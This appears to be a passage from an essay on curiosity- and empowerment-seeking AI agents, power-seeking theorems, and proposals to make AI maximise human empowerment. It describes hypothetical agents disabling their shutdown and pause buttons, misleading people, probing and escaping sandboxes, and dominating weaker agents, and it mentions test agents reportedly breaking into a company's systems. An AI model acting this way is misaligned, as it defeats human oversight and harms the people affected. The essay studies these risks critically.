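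| Describe the agent as bored by new things | Explores less, like such a character | Explores less | Still explores when little depends on it |

Cloos and colleagues tried part of the first change. To complete it, they would also have to remove the advice about hypotheses and let the agent end a session without a message telling it to go on. They didn't try the third change, which is more demanding. A model may fall back on a curious character even if the prompt doesn't describe one.

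The second change could use three boxes. A grey box labelled "7" shows numbers that follow a rule the agent can learn. A humming silver casket always contains the same note, which the agent has already read. A third box shows random digits. A character in a story would choose the casket, and an agent that seeks surprise would stay with the random digits. An agent that seeks information would choose the grey box and leave it once it knew the rule. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a related test, in which an agent chooses between actions that are about equally useful for its task but differ in how informative they are.

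Researchers could test how stable the preference is by penalising exploration. The agent could earn points for sorting files and lose some each time it opened a box. The researchers would raise the penalty until the agent opened a box only half the time, then repeat this with locked rooms, potions and folders, and with differently worded prompts. If that penalty is always around 3 points, the agent probably has a general disposition to explore. If it ranges from 0 to 20 depending on the wording, the agent's behaviour depends on cues in the text.

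The agent might also explore because it expects to need the knowledge later. The memory files on the island encouraged this, since their stated purpose was to guide future behaviour. To test this, researchers could tell an agent that this is its last session and that they will delete its files. But stories about a last day are common, and the agent might imitate them, so the researchers would need a control group that reads the same farewell but keeps its files.

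Developers could test this further because they have access to the model at each stage of training. They could run the three-box test before and after training the model towards a character. If it prefers the casket before and the grey box afterwards, the character training has probably produced the preference for information. They could then train a copy on thousands of stories about people who leave closed boxes alone. If the copy stops opening the casket but still opens the grey box, its preference for information doesn't depend on how people in stories behave.

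## Whether motives without rivalry avoid conflict

An agent that opens a box to learn what is inside has a motive that involves nobody else, and someone else's loss does not in itself benefit it. Some well-known writers conclude that machines with no desire for rivalry would have no reason to fight us.

### No wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate each other because natural selection gave our species a survival instinct and the impulses that go with it. AI never had to evolve in this way, they argued, so it has no such impulse unless somebody builds it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He described intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, whatever that goal is. Humans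 also have a desire for conquest, he wrote, because natural selection is competitive.

The argument has four premises:

1. People wish to dominate others because their ancestors evolved among rivals.
2. Intelligence doesn't produce this wish by itself.
3. Artificial agents don't evolve among rivals, so they need not have the wish.
4. Agents without the wish to dominate have no reason to fight.

The first two are plausible. The third is true of many agents but not all, since the hide-and-seek agents learned entirely through competition, and language models learn from text written by competitive people. An agent can also protect itself without an inherited instinct to do so, as the Mario agent did when it avoided dying.

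The fourth premise is the weak one, because agents with no interest in each other can still need the same thing, as the two robots with one charging dock do.

### One tool, two agents

Suppose two robots, A and B, both seek empowerment. Each can reach 4 distinguishable outcomes (2 bits) without a certain tool and 16 (4 bits) with it, but only one robot can hold the tool at a time. The last column of the table shows the reward a rivalrous robot would get in A's place, defined as its own empowerment minus B's.

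| Situation | A's empowerment | B's empowerment | Reward of a rivalrous A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds the tool | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| A holds it | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 |
| B holds it | 2 bits | 4 bits | −2 |
| Somebody makes a second tool | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |

A rivalrous robot that held the only tool would have a reason to destroy any second tool. A has no such reason, because it gets 4 bits whether or not a second tool exists. This is an advantage of motives without rivalry. But as long as there is only one tool, A loses 2 bits whenever B takes it. If A can prevent this by locking B in a cupboard, A's reward does not penalize doing so.

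Conflict doesn't have to end in a fight. Suppose a fight destroys the tool 20% of the time, and otherwise the winner keeps it. If A and B are equally strong, each can expect 2.8 bits from fighting. Taking turns would give each an average of 3 bits, so both should prefer that. If A would win 90% of fights, it can expect 3.44 bits from fighting, which is more than equal turns would give it. They could still agree that A gets the tool 80% of the time, which gives A 3.6 bits and B 2.4, while B could expect only 2.16 from a fight. So even if neither wishes to dominate, whether they fight depends on how much a fight would destroy and on whether each can trust the other to keep the agreement.

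Power isn't always scarce, though. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that anyone who suggests a topping gets it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person can get what she wants only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves the question of exactly when power is rivalrous in this sense to future research.

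Knowledge is easier to share than tools. If one agent has a map of a building, another can copy it without making the original less useful. But gathering knowledge requires resources that can't be copied. A telescope can point in only one direction at a time, energy used for one experiment can't be used for another, and a patient in a trial can't take the drug and serve as a placebo control at the same time.

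Suppose two agents each need 10 clear nights with the same telescope, and there are only 15 clear nights this year. If they are studying different questions, they can't both finish. If they are studying the same question, 10 nights of shared data are enough for both. Curious agents can therefore avoid some conflicts that empowerment-seekers can't, because two agents can learn from one observation but can't both decide where the telescope points.

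### Would a curious AI value humanity?

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he suggested that curiosity could make an AI safe. An AI that wanted to understand the universe would want humanity to survive, he argued, because people make the universe more interesting. He was still making this argument in late 2025, when he named truth and beauty alongside curiosity as the values an AI needs.

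The writer Scott Alexander objected that scientists are also curious about fruit flies, and this rarely ends well for the flies.

The formulas for curiosity support the objection. Suppose an AI could learn 2 bits a day about a town by watching it, or 5 bits a day by cutting off its electricity and recording what people do. An agent that maximises information gain will cut off the electricity. A reward for novelty or surprise would often favour the same choice, since disasters are rare and hard to predict.

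Musk's argument has some merit. If people became extinct, the AI could never learn whatever they still had to teach it, so it would have a reason to keep some of them alive. But that reason covers people only as a source of information, not their freedom or comfort, and it weakens as the AI learns more. Preserving a small group of people or a detailed record might also be enough. Adding truth and beauty to the AI's motives could help only if they gave it some reason to care how people fare, which the wish to know more doesn't provide.

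### Empowered agents in groups

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated what happens when every agent seeks only its own empowerment. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everybody else's actions as noise. For an agent that cares about a single quantity, such as an angle, their measure comes down to

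empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + J))

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect on that quantity, N is the noise in its sensor, and J is the strength of the other agents' effects. With S = 15, N = 1 and nobody else around, the agent has 2 bits. If other agents add J = 4, it has only 1 bit. The reward doesn't mention the others, but the agent still gains control if it reduces their influence.

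The simplest test used two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment depended on how well it could control its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one down. When the two had similar strength, both could end up upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a weak partner.

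One pendulum came to dominate the other without any motive to do so, unless its partner was strong enough to resist. The pendulums also couldn't communicate, make agreements or move apart, which are the usual ways to settle a conflict. Their behaviour illustrates a possible mechanism but is weak evidence of how often more capable agents would dominate each other.

In a larger simulation, 125 agents moved around a plane at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without any further motive, they all came to move in one direction, and each agent's control over its own heading declined. When each agent sought empowerment, the group split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents kept more control without any of them dominating another.

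Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier agents that tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents had a very similar motive, but they flocked and aligned. The result therefore depended on what the agents could perceive as well as what they sought.

### What the power-seeking theorems predict

Two simulations can't show what agents do in general. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a general result about agents that could have almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) presents a simplified version of their theorem and criticises the conclusions people draw from it.

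The theorem relies on counting. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in. Assigning rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible final states in every order gives 24 reward functions. An agent that cares about the long run goes to the state with a reward of 4. That is the switched-off state in 6 cases and a state in the room in the other 18, so the agent stays switched on under most of these reward functions.

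More generally, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they didn't prove this.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but makes three objections to the argument built on it. One is that avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. An agent may find power useful without pursuing it by every available means. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

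Another objection involves Dreamland, a place that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can move freely between harmless states such as counting different sheep. If a nine-state Dreamland replaces the off switch in the example, it contains the highest reward in three quarters of all rearrangements. By the same counting argument, most agents should go to Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to avoid. The reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much alike also undermines the counting argument about the off switch.

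His last objection is that training doesn't assign reward functions at random, so the number of them that favour an action is a poor guide to how probable the action is. Similarly, there are many ways to harm an old woman who wants to cross the street and only a few to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people might leave an agent with fewer options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

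Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents pursue power by default. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one situation lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and a little more in every direction, practically any agent that maximises expected utility will prefer the first and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Most pairs of situations are harder to compare. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of one third. Or it can raise one outcome to a probability of one half, which leaves the others with one sixth each.

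| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| One particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants the first kind of power, and one that is hard to please wants the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict choices without some knowledge of what agents want. His results predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal, than in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for that and pursuing power is risky.

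Both philosophers therefore conclude that much depends on an agent's actual goals. The goal of an agent that seeks empowerment is known. It is rewarded for having power over what it can perceive, so it seeks that power as an end in itself rather than as a means to something else.

### Power as part of the motive

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that empowerment and curiosity can directly lead very capable agents to seek power, without a further goal for which the power would be useful. In their example, an agent chooses between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. If both offer the same immediate reward, an agent that considers only that reward may be indifferent, but an agent that seeks empowerment goes where it has more control. They warn that even an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out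 of curiosity could also seek power.

Their formal argument is about Self-AIXI, a version of the ideal agent AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. They reinterpret part of its objective so that

estimated empowerment = empowerment − distance from the optimal policy

As the agent learns, its policy approaches the optimal one, the distance shrinks to zero, and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent ends up maximising empowerment.

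This step is doubtful because an agent can correct its estimate of its empowerment without looking for a place where its true empowerment is higher. Suppose an agent in a small cell has 2 bits of empowerment but estimates 1.5. If it learns until its estimate is correct, the estimate rises by half a bit, but the agent is still in the cell with the same control. The paper also has no experiments, and it assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that already considers the true environment possible.

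Even without the proof, the claim about empowerment is nearly true by definition. The claim about curiosity needs more support, because the two motives can lead an agent to opposite choices. In the grid with ice and lava, information gain drew the agent to the ice, where it had little control. A curious agent values control only if control helps it learn. An AI scientist would often value control for this reason, since it could answer more questions with a larger laboratory. But this is the familiar argument about instrumental goals, and it has the same limits.

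### Motives that can be satisfied

An obvious way to avoid conflict is to give agents motives they can satisfy. A homeostatic agent stops taking in energy when it reaches its target level. If two such robots share a charging dock that supplies 100 units a day and each needs 40, both can reach their targets, and neither gains by taking more.

Agents with modest goals still conflict if together they need more than the supply. Even when there is enough for all of them, each agent has to be satisfied with a reasonable chance of reaching its target. Otherwise, a robot that needs 40 units of charge might take 80 in case the charging dock breaks down tomorrow, much as Bostrom's machine might keep checking its 32 paperclips.

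A designer can also limit how single-mindedly an agent pursues its goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use soft maximisation, in which an agent usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one. In their system all values are negative, and the probability of an action is proportional to its value's distance from zero, raised to the power −β. With β = 5, an action worth −1 is 32 times as likely as one worth −2, so an agent choosing between the two picks the better one about 97% of the time. They hope this will reduce the damage if their measure of value leaves out something important. But soft maximisation doesn't make the agent seek less, so a soft maximiser in A's place would still usually take the tool.

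Satisfaction also discourages growth. If A is content with 2 bits, it will leave the tool to B, but it will have no reason to invent a second tool.

### Exploring where nobody else is affected

Another idea is to let an agent explore in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a simulation, where nothing it does can harm anyone. Dreamland would be a good sandbox for an empowerment-seeker. If the agent could control and perceive which of the nine states it was in, it would have log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of empowerment there, compared with 1.6 in the three-state room, so it would enter voluntarily and not want to leave.

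A curious agent is harder to contain. Once it has learned most of what a finite sandbox can teach it, it may learn more by investigating the sandbox's boundary than anything else inside. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test was scored. Designers could keep adding new material to the sandbox, but they would have to do so as fast as the agent learns. An empowerment-seeker might also become a problem if it discovered that the outside world contained the switch for its simulation, since controlling that switch would give it more options than any state inside.

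Agents could expand into places where nobody else has a claim, such as the sea floor or an uninhabited planet. That would avoid conflict over the place itself. Getting there still takes fuel, metal and computing time that others could have used. An agent also has to recognise unwritten claims, such as those of people who will want to live there later.

Peaceful expansion can upset a balance of strength. Suppose two agents start with 10 units of resources each. If one doubles its resources every year on unclaimed land and the other doesn't grow, after five years they have 320 and 10. The larger agent hasn't taken anything from the smaller one, but if they later want the same tool, they will be very unequal opponents.

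### Making human empowerment the objective

A more ambitious remedy is to reward an AI for somebody else's empowerment. Jacob Cannell proposed this in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. People have very different values, but nearly everyone needs options to pursue them. An AI that maximised human empowerment could therefore be useful to people without first learning everything they care about.

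Shah and colleagues tested a simple version with their pendulums by changing one agent's objective so that it maximised its partner's empowerment, while the partner still sought its own. With this help, the partner could stand upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone. When both agents sought their own empowerment, the stronger one had come to dominate the other.

People want more than options, however. Somebody who marries, has a child or spends her savings on a house gives up options on purpose. An AI that considered only her options would have a reason to talk her out of it.

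Heitzig and Potham propose a more careful measure of human power. They consider a wide range of goals *g* that a person might have, estimate the probability V(g) that she would succeed at each if she tried, and calculate

power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The measure favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a person who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit, while a person with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits. The measure also accounts for human error, so if people make more mistakes when they have more choices, the AI should offer a manageable number. When the model's rationality parameter, which sets how often a person makes errors, is 2, the best menu has about six options.

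The AI's reward also protects people who have little power. Apart from an exponent that doesn't affect this comparison, the reward at any moment is

−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)

where X is 2 to the power of a person's bits, roughly the number of goals she can reliably reach. If two people have two options each, the reward is −1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, her term alone is −1, and the total falls below −1 no matter how many options the other person gets. An AI with this reward therefore can't justify removing one person's last choice by giving somebody else a million.

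As a first test, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated robot and a human in a small grid, with a locked door between the human and part of the grid. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This was a very easy case because only one person was present and nobody lost anything when the door opened.

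Their theoretical analysis of harder cases found several failures:

- A robot that does research for people may become more powerful than they are, because only the robot understands some of the results.
- It may mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helps them reach their goals.
- It may disable the button that destroys it, because it couldn't help anyone afterwards. If it considers itself very helpful, it may disable the pause button as well.

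The last case recreates the original problem because a person who wants to switch the robot off can't, even though the robot has no wish to dominate and acts only to increase people's power. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether all of these behaviors are undesirable, since the robot engages in them only when they increase total human power by its measure. But that reply depends on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness, which people might want to overrule. The researchers call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

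Another question is whose empowerment should count. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, 99 agents in a flock maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained control over its direction and moved against the rest, which lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom of movement.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem with an assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued its own goals. All three were simulated agents on a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment (the influence the user's actions actually had) and others to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if it had less influence over its future than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. The table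 shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander, whose empowerment wasn't part of their reward. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. A random assistant would sometimes have moved that box by accident, so some of the measured disempowerment was a failure to help.

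More ability didn't always make the assistant worse for the bystander. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without blocking the bystander. The ability to freeze the bystander made a large difference only when the assistant inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's future, so it had less to gain from stopping the bystander.

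The researchers then rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others, and the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the user and the bystander equally, and they acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. With more bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.
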